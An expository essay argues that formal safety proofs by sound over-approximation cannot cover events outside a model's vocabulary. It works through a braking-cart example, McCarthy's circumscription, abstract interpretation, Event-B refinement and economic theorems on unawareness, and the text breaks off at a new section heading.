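# Why sound over-approximation cannot cover events its model cannot express

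## How a safety proof covers behaviour nobody has tested

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip makers have relied on it for decades, and researchers have since extended it to robots, aircraft and cars. When the requirement is that something bad never happens, such as a robot running into a wall, the result is called a safety proof. The proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. It covers every behaviour the model permits, most of which nobody will ever see.

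The usual alternative is testing, on the road or in a simulator. Tests find bugs but cannot show that none remain, because each result holds only for the scenario tested, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. Rare accidents also require an impractical amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated the amount for the car-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public will accept self-driving cars only when they are a thousand times safer, the target is one per billion hours, and supporting that figure by driving alone takes about 30 billion miles. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would not establish the rate,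 since a car that averages one per billion hours has at least a 13% chance of having none in that time. After any change to the planning software, the count starts again.

### States, disturbances and reachable sets

A proof covers all runs together instead of checking them one by one. Consider a cart that starts more than 10 m from a fixed wall and rolls straight towards it at no more than 10 m/s. When the cart is 10 m from the wall, the controller signals the brakes. They take hold within 0.1 s and then slow the cart at 6 m/s² or more until it stops, after which it stays still. Can the cart hit the wall?

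The *state* of the cart is the set of values, at one moment, of the quantities the model tracks. These state variables are the distance to the wall, the speed, whether the controller has ordered the brakes on, and how long ago it did so. A *transition* is a step from one state to another. Some are jumps, such as the brakes taking hold, and others are stretches of motion that follow a differential equation.

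A *disturbance* is an influence whose exact value the model leaves open within a stated limit. The cart has two, the delay before the brakes take hold and the strength of the braking. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) uses the standard reading, in which a disturbance can take any value within its bound at any time, with no probabilities attached. The proof therefore has to hold whether the braking stays at exactly 6 m/s² throughout or switches between 6 and 9 m/s² a hundred times a second. Mitsch and colleagues treat obstacles the same way. Their model of a robot doesn't search for the nearest obstacle but allows any obstacle to be chosen, so whatever is proved for every choice also holds for the nearest.

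In the general form that Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, give, the state x changes according to an equation

x′(t) = f(x(t), w(t)), with w(t) always in W,

where w is the disturbance and W the set of values its bound permits. The *reachable set* R contains every state that the model can get into from any permitted starting state, under any disturbance that stays in W. Call the states that must never occur the unsafe set, U. For the cart, U contains the states in which the distance to the wall is zero or less. The model is safe if R and U have no state in common.

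R usually cannot be computed exactly. For many kinds of system, including some that switch between a few modes and move at a constant rate in each, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Analysts therefore compute a larger set O that is sure to contain R and is easier to handle, such as a box or an ellipsoid. This set is called an *over-approximation*. If O and U have no states in common, then neither do R and U, because every state in R is also in O. This argument never requires anyone to list the trajectories. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the same test for models that advance in discrete steps, in work on car brakes. At every step, the set of outputs the model can produce must contain none of the unsafe outputs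 for that step.

An analysis is *sound* if it never omits a behaviour of the model it analyses. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains that O may overlap U even when R does not, so a sound analysis can report a safe system as unsafe, but never an unsafe system as safe. Suppose an analyst rounds the cart's braking down to 5 m/s² to keep the arithmetic simple. The computed stopping distance is then 11 m, which is past the wall, so the analysis raises a false alarm and the analyst has to redo the computation with a tighter bound.

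A proof can also combine several sound steps and remain sound. Edwards and colleagues first replace a complicated model with a simpler one, made up of a neural network and a certified bound on how far the network departs from the original. They then over-approximate the simpler model's reachable set. Both steps can only add behaviours, so if the resulting set contains no unsafe states, the original model is safe too.

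Another way to get a suitable O, without step-by-step computation, is to find an *invariant*. This is a set of states, or a condition that describes one, which the system cannot leave once it is inside. If an invariant contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, the model is safe for all time by induction, because the condition holds at the start and each transition preserves it.

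### The stopping distance of the cart

Let v be the cart's speed when it is 10 m from the wall, τ the delay before the brakes take hold, and b the braking, for the moment constant. During the delay the cart covers at most vτ. After that it needs a time v/b to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The total is

vτ + v²/(2b).

This grows with v and τ and shrinks as b grows, so the worst case combines the highest speed, the longest delay and the weakest braking:

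10 × 0.1 + 10²/(2 × 6) = 1 + 100/12 = 9.33 m.

The cart stops with at least 0.67 m to spare.

An invariant is useful here because real braking is never constant. Once the brakes take hold, the quantity d − v²/12 never shrinks, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. The distance d falls at the rate v, and v²/12 falls at the rate vb/6, where b is the braking at that instant. Since b is at least 6, v²/12 falls at least as fast as d. When the brakes take hold, d is at least 9 m and v²/12 is at most 8.33 m, so the difference starts at 0.67 m or more and stays there. Since v²/12 is never negative, d is never below 0.67 m, however the braking fluctuates above its lower limit.

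A test checks a single combination of speed, delay and braking. For example, a cart travelling at 8 m/s, with a delay of 0.05 s and steady braking of 7 m/s², should stop in 4.97 m. The invariant covers this combination and infinitely many others.

The published proofs about robots and cars contain the same formula with more terms. In the simplest model of Mitsch and colleagues, where obstacles stand still, the robot may accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle is greater than

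v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Here A is the greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking and ε the longest time the controller can take to react. Without a limit on reaction time, the controller might never run, so the system would not be safe. The cart cannot exceed 10 m/s, so A is zero here and the formula reduces to v²/(2b) + εv, which is again 9.33 m. They did the proof in KeYmaera, a program for building and checking such proofs, and left the bounds as symbols, so the result holds for all their values.

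Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the minimum gap between a car and the one it follows, which also comes to 9.33 m if the car in front is standing still and the one behind does not accelerate. Their inductive proof assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than a set limit. They acknowledge that if it does, the proof fails and the cars may crash. A higher limit makes the assumption safer but requires more cautious driving. With an infinite limit, the follower must treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and traffic stops flowing. They want regulators to set the values.

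The proof shows that the cart stops short of a fixed wall if it starts more than 10 m away, never exceeds 10 m/s, applies its brakes within 0.1 s of reaching the 10 m mark, and then always slows by at least 6 m/s². It gives no reason to believe that these conditions hold. Mitsch and colleagues write that verification can show that a model is free of bugs "but cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Applying the result to a physical cart requires a second containment, that the model permits everything the real cart can do, which has to be checked by measurement.

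### The boat and the sea monster

The list of conditions after the "if" is short, and none of them concerns oil on the floor, for example. Artificial intelligence researchers met the problem of unlisted conditions in the 1970s, when they tried to write common sense down in logic. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) considered the rule that people who get into a boat, propel it to the opposite shore and get out will then be on the opposite shore. The rule is false because the boat may leak or have no oars. One can add those exceptions, but a critic will always find another. McCarthy suggested a passing hawk dropping a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, and "some other event that no-one has previously thought of". The *qualification problem* is that no rule about an action can list everything that might prevent it. At best, one can write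 that the boat will get across unless something prevents it, but a program then needs a reason to conclude that nothing does.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* develops a remedy using an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard representation records only the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. It can be solved in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

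Circumscription deals with him by assuming that a property belongs only to those things that the known facts force to have it. Let A(P) be the facts, in which a property P occurs, such as "prevents the crossing". The rule is that for any property Φ,

if A(Φ) holds, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P also has Φ.

P applies only where the facts require it. Let Φ be a property that nothing has. If the facts are still true when Φ replaces P, they don't require any obstacle to exist. In that case, the rule implies that nothing has P, so the boat gets across.

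*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), published in the same year as McCarthy's lecture, described the corresponding habit in databases and named it the closed-world assumption: if nobody can derive a positive fact from the database, its negation counts as true. Reiter finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse and concludes that it does not fly there. Storing all the negative facts would be hopeless because they far outnumber the positive ones. The convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which Reiter thought reasonable for most applications. An airline has that knowledge of its own timetable, but nobody has it of a river bank.

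Both methods assume that whatever is neither stated nor derivable does not happen, a rule we can call *default closure*. Its conclusions are provisional. If we added to the puzzle that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat leaks, we would contradict nothing in the original text, but we would have to drop the conclusion that only the boat matters and that it will float. In ordinary logic, what follows from some premises still follows when we add more, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls monotony. Its stock example of reasoning without this property is Tweety, a bird we assume can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. According to McCarthy, circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles and as a rule of conjecture in life.

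Over-approximation considers every problem the bounds permit and checks that none does harm, whereas default closure assumes as few problems as the facts permit. An engineer with a leaky boat would represent the leak rate as a variable, let it take any value up to some limit, and show that the boat reaches the far bank before it sinks at every one of those rates. If somebody then measures the leak and finds it within the limit, the engineer doesn't have to withdraw the conclusion. Likewise, learning that the cart's brakes manage 8 m/s², or that they take hold in 0.03 s, doesn't change the proof, because it already covers both values.

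The proof holds for every behaviour the model can express, so it does not assume that the brakes will be good or the delay short. But the engineer could allow for every leak only after giving the leak a variable. The three counts in the puzzle cannot represent a leak or a sea monster, so a proof about those counts covers neither.

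## Why the widest set of behaviours is still limited by the model's vocabulary

An engineer who distrusts a proof about the boat can ask for a wider over-approximation. If the three counts could take any values, the model would permit eleven cannibals on one bank, or minus two boats, but it still could not represent a leak. The limit comes from the model's *vocabulary*, which consists of its state variables and event types (the kinds of step or occurrence it allows). *Ontological closure* is the exclusion of events because the model has no variable or event type to describe them. It takes effect without anyone adopting a rule, and widening the bounds does not undo it.

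### The top element

The general theory of sound over-approximation is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws each execution of a program as a curve x(t), where x(t) lists the values of the program's input, state and output variables at time t. The set of all such curves is the *concrete semantics*, and the over-approximation is a larger set that a computer can represent.

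Let C be the set of states that can occur, and A a description that a computer can store, such as "v is between 0 and 10". The *concretization function* γ turns a description into the set of all states that fit it. In this notation, soundness means that

C ⊆ γ(A).

Analysts prove soundness one step at a time. Let f be the effect of a step on a set of states, f♯ the matching operation on descriptions, and γ(a) the set of states that description a covers. *A Modular Framework for Stack-Heap and Value Abstractions (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a condition that amounts here to f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every a. Suppose a description puts the cart between 9.5 and 10 m from the wall at a speed between 8 and 10 m/s, with the brakes not yet working. In the next 0.05 s the cart rolls between 0.4 and 0.5 m, so its distance ends up between 9.0 and 9.6 m. Any f♯ whose result includes that whole interval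 is sound for the distance. Both sides of the condition are sets of states of the same model, so the condition does not compare the model with the physical floor.

Analysts need a widest description, the *top element* ⊤, for when they have lost all information about the state. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, begin with a set Σ of states. The top element stands for all finite sequences of these states if the analysis concerns whole executions, for Σ itself if it concerns reachable states, and for all combinations of n real numbers if it concerns n numerical variables. They remark that one system can have different semantics "depending on the details being recorded". Somebody therefore chooses the n variables before the analysis starts, and widening a description never adds a new one.

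A small example in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* has five states and seven descriptions, which stand for the sets ∅, {1, 2}, {3}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. If the system might be in state 1 or state 4, the only description that covers both is the last one, ⊤, so the analysis must also allow for states 2, 3 and 5, which may never occur. Even ⊤ does not cover a sixth state, because the model has only five.

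In general,

C ⊆ γ(A) ⊆ γ(⊤) = Σ.

Soundness guarantees the first inclusion, and a coarser analysis only moves γ(A) closer to Σ. For the cart, Σ contains every combination of distance, speed, brake order and time since that order, including a cart 3 m beyond the wall at 1000 m/s. The top element therefore overlaps the unsafe set and cannot be used to prove the cart safe. Yet Σ still has no separate state for a cart that has lost its load, because a loaded cart and an empty one with the same four values count as the same state.

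Cousot acknowledges in a footnote that a property can hold for a model but fail for the system modelled. He adds that this happens too often with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

### Chaos over a fixed alphabet

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), introduced by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, is a language for modelling behaviour as sequences of events. Each process has an alphabet, the set of events in which it can take part, and its traces are the finite sequences of those events that it can perform. For the cart, the alphabet might be *order* (the controller orders the brakes on), *grip* (the brakes take hold) and *stop* (the cart comes to rest).

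The least predictable process over an alphabet is called CHAOS. It can perform any event in the alphabet at any time, refuse any of them, or continue internal activity forever. CSP uses it for what follows an undefined operation such as division by zero, when anything may happen. Every process with the same alphabet *refines* CHAOS, meaning CHAOS can do whatever that process can do. Over the cart's alphabet, CHAOS includes a cart that stops before anyone orders the brakes on and one whose brakes grip forty times in a row. It does not include the brakes releasing, because the alphabet has no *release* event.

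Events outside a process's alphabet can still happen in other processes that run alongside it. The process takes no part in them, and its state doesn't change. For example, an engineer could add a power supply with the event *restart* and run it in parallel with the cart. The combined model would then allow a restart at any moment, but no restart would affect the brakes.

Engineers often add events as a design progresses. Event-B is a method for developing systems in stages, starting from a simple machine with a few variables and events and adding detail at each stage. Schneider, Treharne and Wehrheim (2011), in *A CSP Account of Event-B Refinement*, explain that the developer must prove at each stage that every event of the new machine matches either an event of the old machine or *skip*, the step that changes nothing. Let v be the old variables, w the new ones, and J(v, w) the condition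 that links them. If a new event changes w to w′, then J(v, w′) must hold with v unchanged. Schneider and colleagues translate this into CSP and show that, provided the new events cannot go on for ever, hiding them leaves only traces that the old machine already had.

Boiten, in *Introducing extra operations in refinement*, describes two versions of a queue that always gives out its smallest number. The first keeps the numbers in an unordered collection. The second keeps them in a list and has an extra operation that sorts the list. Sorting changes the list but not the collection, so it refines skip, the operation that changes nothing.

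Méry and Singh (2014), in *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B*, developed a model of retractable landing gear this way. Their first machine has two variables, the position of the pilot's button and the phase of the gear, which is moving up, moving down, halted up or halted down. The second adds doors, the third the gears themselves, the fourth sensors and the fifth hydraulic valves. The first three have no variable for whether the aircraft is in the air. If the pilot presses UP when the gear is down, it retracts, and the model does not distinguish an aircraft in flight from one parked at the gate. Méry and Singh knew this and put off the case of a "crazy" pilot who retracts the gear on the ground. The fourth machine has a sensor on the shock absorber that detects when the aircraft is on the ground, and they assume that the sensors can be trusted.

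The developers could add sensors in the fourth machine without affecting earlier results because the new events do not change the old variables. A hydraulic failure that let the gear drop would change the gear's phase, one of the two original variables. Such an event would not refine skip, so the developers could not simply add it to the fifth machine. They would have to go back to the first machine and redo every proof the failure affects.

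Another option is to add operations without restricting what they do. Boiten warns that the old operations may all have preserved some condition that nobody wrote down, and a new one can break it, make unsafe states reachable and invalidate the earlier safety analysis. The old proof still holds if a new event does not change the old variables, because the event cannot affect anything the proof is about. If the event changes those variables in a way that no old event could, the proof no longer applies.

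### What every safety proof has to exclude

An elementary argument extends this to proofs in any formalism. For a given controller, let K be the set of all conceivable circumstances in which it might run. Each circumstance includes every detail, even those no one has words for. Let H be the subset of K in which the controller causes harm. A safety proof has premises P₁, …, Pₙ, each true or false in each circumstance. The proof is valid if the controller causes no harm in any circumstance where all the premises are true.

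*Claim.* If k is a circumstance in H, then at least one premise of any valid safety proof is false in k.

*Proof.* Suppose that every premise is true in k. Since the proof is valid, the controller causes no harm in k, so k is not in H, which is a contradiction.

If a proof had no premises, no premise could be false in k, so the proof could be valid only if H were empty. If the controller would cause harm in some conceivable circumstance, there is therefore no valid proof without premises.

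The premises here include those that connect the model to the world. The cart theorem concludes only that the distance to the wall never reaches zero. To conclude that nobody gets hurt, one also has to assume that the model permits everything the physical cart can do, and that no harm occurs while the distance is above zero. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, list four conditions on which any safety proof for a deployed system depends and which it does not establish:

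- The program that checks the proof is sound, so it accepts only genuine proofs.
- The mathematical theory in which the proof is written is consistent.
- The mathematical definitions are adequate, so that "safe" in the proof means what people mean by it.
- The schema is adequate, meaning the rules that link the symbols of the model to the deployed system.

A harm missing from the unsafe set would violate the third condition, and an event missing from the model the fourth.

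The claim does not settle whether a harmful circumstance will ever occur, and a premise does no damage if it excludes only things that never happen. A premise can also exclude events even if they do not appear in it. For example, "The cart always slows by at least 6 m/s²" rules out any oil, ice, snapped brake cable or push from behind that would make the cart slow by less.

### Bounds limit effects, whatever the cause

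That premise includes no causes, so a defender of over-approximation can reply that the vocabulary has to describe what happens to the cart but not why it happens. On this view, engineers only have to ask how large the combined effect of everything that might go wrong can be, without listing each possibility.

To make this exact, let x be the variables in the model and z all the hidden ones, of whatever number and kind. F(x) is the set of rates of change that the model permits in state x. The physical system follows some law x′ = g(x, z), and nobody needs to know g or z. Suppose that

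1. g(x, z) is in F(x) for every combination of x and z that ever occurs, and
2. harm depends only on x, and occurs only when x is in the unsafe set U.

By condition 1, the physical system's rate of change is always one that the model permits, so in any run the values of x follow one of the model's trajectories and stay in the reachable set R. The proof has shown that R and U have no state in common, so x never enters U and, by condition 2, no harm occurs. The same argument covers sudden jumps in x if the model permits them.

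Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning when they replace a complicated model with a neural network. Their original model is x′ = f(x) + d, where the disturbance d is never larger than δ, and the network N differs from f by at most ε − δ. They analyse x′ = N(x) + d with a larger disturbance bound, ε, which covers both the original disturbance and the network's error because (ε − δ) + δ = ε. The function f can have almost any form, and the analysis of the simpler model uses only the size of the error.

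Under this reply, the cart's proof already covers worn pads, damp concrete, a heavier load and undiscovered causes, provided the cart still decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. The reply also answers McCarthy's critic, who can always think of one more thing that might happen to the boat. If the model lets the engine's thrust take any value from zero to full, it covers the hawk over the exhaust stack even if nobody has thought of that possibility. In control theory, small-gain proofs apply the same idea to whole unmodelled subsystems.

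The reply is correct whenever both conditions hold, but either can fail. Condition 1 requires that no hidden variable ever pushes x outside the permitted range. Edwards and colleagues can check their version because f and N are formulas on a computer. Nobody has a formula for everything that affects a physical cart, so the evidence has to come from physics and measurement. A week of braking tests on a dry floor covers only the influences present that week.

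A very large F(x) would guarantee condition 1, but the cart has only 0.67 m to spare. With the other values at their worst, the proof still works if the braking can fall to 5.6 m/s², or if the delay can grow to 0.16 s. At 5.5 m/s², the reachable set includes the wall. If F(x) contained every rate of change, the cart could reach any distance at any speed, and the analysis would again give the top element.

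Condition 2 fails if two runs can have the same values of x throughout but somebody gets hurt in only one of them. Adjusting F(x) cannot fix this, because the two runs are identical in the model.

### Four ways to break the cart proof

**Oil on the floor.** Suppose oil cuts the braking to 3 m/s². The stopping distance becomes

10 × 0.1 + 10²/(2 × 3) = 17.67 m,

and the cart hits the wall at 6.8 m/s. The model has all the variables it needs to describe this, and only the disturbance bound is wrong. If the engineer changes the bound to 3 m/s² and has the controller signal the brakes at 18 m instead of 10 m, the proof works again.

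Suppose the wall is really a gate that slides towards the cart at 0.5 m/s. The cart needs 0.1 + 10/6 = 1.77 s to stop, and in that time the gate advances 0.88 m, more than the 0.67 m margin. In the model, the distance shrinks at the cart's speed, v, but with the moving gate it shrinks at v + 0.5. No choice of braking or delay can represent this, so the engineer has to add a variable for the gate's speed. Earlier braking alone will not restore the proof. The gate must also stop, because otherwise it will eventually hit the cart even when the cart is stationary.

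Suppose the controller crashes while the cart is braking, and the brakes release for 0.2 s until it restarts. The cart coasts up to 2 m further, and a release at any speed above 3.33 m/s uses up the margin. The proof by induction shows that every transition in the model preserves the invariant, but the brake release is not one of those transitions.

To represent the release, the model needs a new event type, with a timer that ends each release after 0.2 s and a limit on how many can occur. With one restart, the worst-case stopping distance is then 11.33 m, so braking from 12 m is enough. Lowering the braking bound to zero instead would allow zero braking indefinitely, making a proof impossible.

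Suppose the cart carries an unsecured crate, and the coefficient of friction between them is 0.5. Friction can then slow the crate by at most about 4.9 m/s². When the cart slows at 6 m/s², the crate slides forward almost 1.9 m relative to it, or falls off the front if the platform is too short. The cart still stops 0.67 m short of the wall, as the theorem guarantees, but a falling crate can hit someone standing in front of the cart.

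The first three cases violate condition 1, because each changes the cart's distance or speed in a way that the model does not permit. The sliding load violates condition 2. To cover it, the engineer has to add variables for the crate, a new set of unsafe states and an upper limit on braking. The model had no such limit because stronger braking could only stop the cart sooner. With the 10 m mark, the cart must brake at more than 5.56 m/s² to miss the wall but less than 4.9 m/s² to keep the crate in place. It cannot do both, so it has to start braking earlier.

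### Is this only the observation that proofs have premises?

People who work in formal verification may already know that every proof has premises, and the result about excluded circumstances takes only a few lines of elementary logic. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) notes that most people in the field ignored an earlier attack along these lines because they knew the hazards well. He proposes weighing the hazards instead. In his experience, the main worry is incorrect formalization, where a verification "can be sound and complete but may not mean what we think it means". Incompleteness comes next, and flaws in the verification software are far less of a concern. For a system with a simple verified backup channel, he believes an assessor could put the probability of a flaw at around 1 in 10,000 each for incorrect formalization and incompleteness, and 1 in 100,000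 for the verification software.

The objection is right about the logic, but some premises are easier to find and dispute than others. Rushby points out that some verification systems, such as PVS, identify every axiom and definition on which a conclusion depends, so that reviewers can scrutinise them closely. For the cart, that list would include the premise that braking is at least 6 m/s². A reviewer can ask where the figure came from, measure the braking on a wet floor, or rerun the analysis with 5 m/s² to see whether the conclusion still holds.

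No line would include the premise that the gate is stationary, because the model has no term for a gate's speed. One line would give v as the rate at which the distance shrinks, and a reviewer who happened to think of moving gates could see that it might be false. The restart is harder to find because the relevant premise is that the list of transitions is complete. For the crate, a reviewer could confirm every line by measurement and the accident would still happen.

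| Circumstance | What the model got wrong | Statement in the model that becomes false | What the engineer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil on the floor | Disturbance bound | Braking is at least 6 m/s² | A new number |
| Moving gate | Missing variable | The distance shrinks at the rate v | The gate's speed, with a bound |
| Controller restart | Missing event type | The listed transitions are the only ones | A release event, a timer and a limit on restarts |
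| Sliding load | Unmodelled harm | None | Variables for the crate and new unsafe states |

An engineer can write "the load stays on the cart" in a document next to the proof, but only after thinking of the load. The original model cannot express this assumption, so nobody can vary it there to see how much depends on it. Engineers tend to notice a bound that is too generous because it causes false alarms, but a missing variable causes none. Theorems about unawareness in logic and economics concern the same difficulty for any reasoner who lacks a concept.

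The cart proof is no better than default closure when something outside the vocabulary has effects that the bounds do not cover. Neither allows for the falling crate, for example. When the effects stay within the bounds, the proof is still better because it holds even for causes that nobody has named, whereas default closure relies on assuming that there are no such causes.

If someone finds oil on the floor, a program that reasons by default has to withdraw its conclusion that the cart will stop in time. The cart theorem remains true, because it covers only carts that slow by at least 6 m/s². The engineer can see that this premise failed, replace 6 with 3 in the formula and calculate the new stopping distance. If the crate falls off, the engineer can't make a similar correction, because no number in the formula represents that event.

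## Theorems about reasoning with a missing concept

An engineer who wonders whether the crate will slide can measure or bound the friction, but one who has never thought of the crate would not know to do either. Economists and logicians call this lack of a concept *unawareness*, to distinguish it from ordinary ignorance, and have proved several theorems about how to represent it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations might rule out his driveway. He does not know that the regulations rule it out, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. People who are merely ignorant usually know that they are, as when someone knows that they don't know tomorrow's weather.

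### The 1998 theorem

The standard model of knowledge in economics starts from a set Ω of states. An *event* here is any set of states, such as all those in which it rains, and not a kind of step as in a verification model. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E holds, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬E contains all the states outside E. Dekel and colleagues put three conditions on unawareness:

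- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of the particular event E.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A model of Sherlock Holmes's assistant Watson shows what AU introspection rules out. The dog barks if a man breaks in (state a), the cat howls if a strange dog breaks in (state b), and the house stays silent if nobody comes (state c). Watson recognises a and b from the noise but concludes nothing from silence, so in c he still thinks all three states possible. An agent knows an event if it contains every state she thinks possible, so in c Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he would know that only in b. He therefore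 seems unaware of the burglar. But the event "Watson is unaware of the burglar" is {c}, and in every state he knows that he does not know {c}. He is therefore aware of his own unawareness of the burglar, which Dekel and colleagues consider unreasonable.

Their theorem needs one more assumption, *necessitation*: K(Ω) = Ω. It means that the agent always knows trivial truths, such as that it will either rain or not. The proof takes one line:

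U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement is Ω. By necessitation, the agent knows Ω in every state, so the set of states in which she doesn't know it is empty. Hence U(E) is empty for every E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

To see why, suppose an engineer is unaware of the crate. The conditions imply that she cannot know the statement "I do not know that I am unaware of the crate". But KU introspection makes that statement true in every state, so it is the same set of states as "it will rain or it will not", which she does know.

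A second version replaces necessitation with *monotonicity*: if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). The chain still gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Every event F is a subset of Ω, so an agent who does not know Ω cannot know F either, and therefore

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for all E and F.

An agent who is unaware of one thing then knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues get a similar result from the weaker assumption that anyone aware of an event E knows trivial truths about E. Under this assumption, an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of all events and knows nothing.

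They trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If the agent has never thought of the crate, the states she imagines should leave open whether it falls, but a standard state makes every proposition either true or false.

### Objections to the theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it establishes the claim in the 1998 paper's title. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only help specify what an agent thinks possible. For example, an economist studying rational players who believe each other to be irrational has to include states with irrational players. The arguments for the three conditions support them only in the first kind of state, but the proof needs them to hold in every state.

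Fritz and Lederman construct a model with one real state, α, and two others. Necessitation holds throughout, and all three conditions hold at α, yet the agent is unaware of an event E there. KU introspection fails at one of the other states, which belongs to K(U(E)). The complement of K(U(E)) excludes that state, so it is smaller than Ω. At α the agent considers the excluded state possible, so she does not know the complement, and the contradiction does not arise.

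Fritz and Lederman then prove a triviality result of their own, which requires its conditions to hold only at real states. Suppose that anyone aware of ¬E is aware of E, and that anyone aware of E ∩ F is aware of both E and F. Since E = E ∩ Ω, an agent aware of some event E is also aware of Ω, and therefore of its complement ∅. But ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it, and they argue that the condition on E ∩ F fails for two of these three kinds of awareness.

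Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, also rejects that condition, because events are not sentences. For example, the event "the cart stops short" is the same set of states as "the cart stops short, and either it stops short or the crate falls off". An engineer who has never thought of crates can think about that event, although she could not understand the longer sentence. The same distinction leads Holliday to weaken plausibility. If nobody could ever know F, then ¬K(F) is Ω, and plausibility implies that whoever knows the trivial event Ω is aware of F. Holliday drops the second half of plausibility in such cases, which makes unawareness possible.

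Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, weakens necessitation by allowing a state in which the agent considers no state possible and knows nothing, not even Ω. This adds little because the monotonicity version already allows an agent who is unaware and knows nothing. In another state of Rathke's example, the agent is unaware of something and knows Ω, but AU introspection fails.

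So the title is too strong, because a single state space can represent some kinds of unawareness. But this does not help the engineer who has forgotten the crate. In all these models, a modeller first writes down Ω, and Ω distinguishes a fallen crate from a secure one only if the modeller has thought of crates.

### A separate space for each vocabulary

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with a *lattice* of spaces, ordered by how rich their vocabularies are. For any group of spaces, the lattice contains a least rich space that covers all their vocabularies and a richest space whose vocabulary is contained in each of theirs.

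The cart example needs only two state spaces. Let s mean that the cart stops short of the wall, and let c mean that the crate stays on the cart. The poorer space has the states s and ¬s. The richer space has the states (s, c), (s, ¬c), (¬s, c) and (¬s, ¬c). A *projection* maps each richer state to a poorer one by erasing the fact about the crate, so both (s, c) and (s, ¬c) map to s.

An event consists of some states in one space, together with all the states in richer spaces that project to them. "The cart stops short" is {s, (s, c), (s, ¬c)}. "The crate stays on" is {(s, c), (¬s, c)}, and its negation is {(s, ¬c), (¬s, ¬c)}. The states s and ¬s belong to neither of these last two events, because they are in the poorer space, which has no term for the crate.

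Suppose the true state is (s, ¬c), and an engineer who has never thought of the crate sees the cart stop. The only state she considers possible is s. This state lies in "the cart stops short", so she knows that the cart stops short. It lies neither in "the crate stays on" nor in its negation, so she knows neither. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know whether the crate stays on, because that statement mentions the crate too, so s lies outside it.

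The 1998 proof now fails at necessitation. If the engineer never thinks of the crate in any state, "I do not know that I am unaware of the crate" is true in all four richer states. When those states made up the whole of Ω, necessitation implied that she knew the statement, but here she considers only s possible, so she does not know it. Holliday objects that Heifetz and colleagues have changed KU introspection. The original condition would require K(U(E)) to be the least event in their ordering, but in their version it is a contradiction in the vocabulary of E, which is not the least event.

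Somebody still has to supply the four-state space. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate the general construction with three facts and one space for each subset of them, eight spaces in all. None of the eight includes a fact that was left out of the original set.

Schipper's survey *Awareness* (2014) describes the whole structure as the analyst's model, which contains each agent's own model. His running example is a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would cut the value by $20 but not of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. If each possibility has a one-half chance, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer at $110, so both would gladly trade at $100. Only the analyst has the space that includes both possibilities, where a share is worth $100 on average. Showing this space to the buyer would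 make her aware of the lawsuit.

An engineer can likewise use a lattice to describe what a colleague has overlooked, or what she overlooked last year, but not to find what she is overlooking now, because she would need the richer space to draw the lattice.

### Suspecting that something is missing

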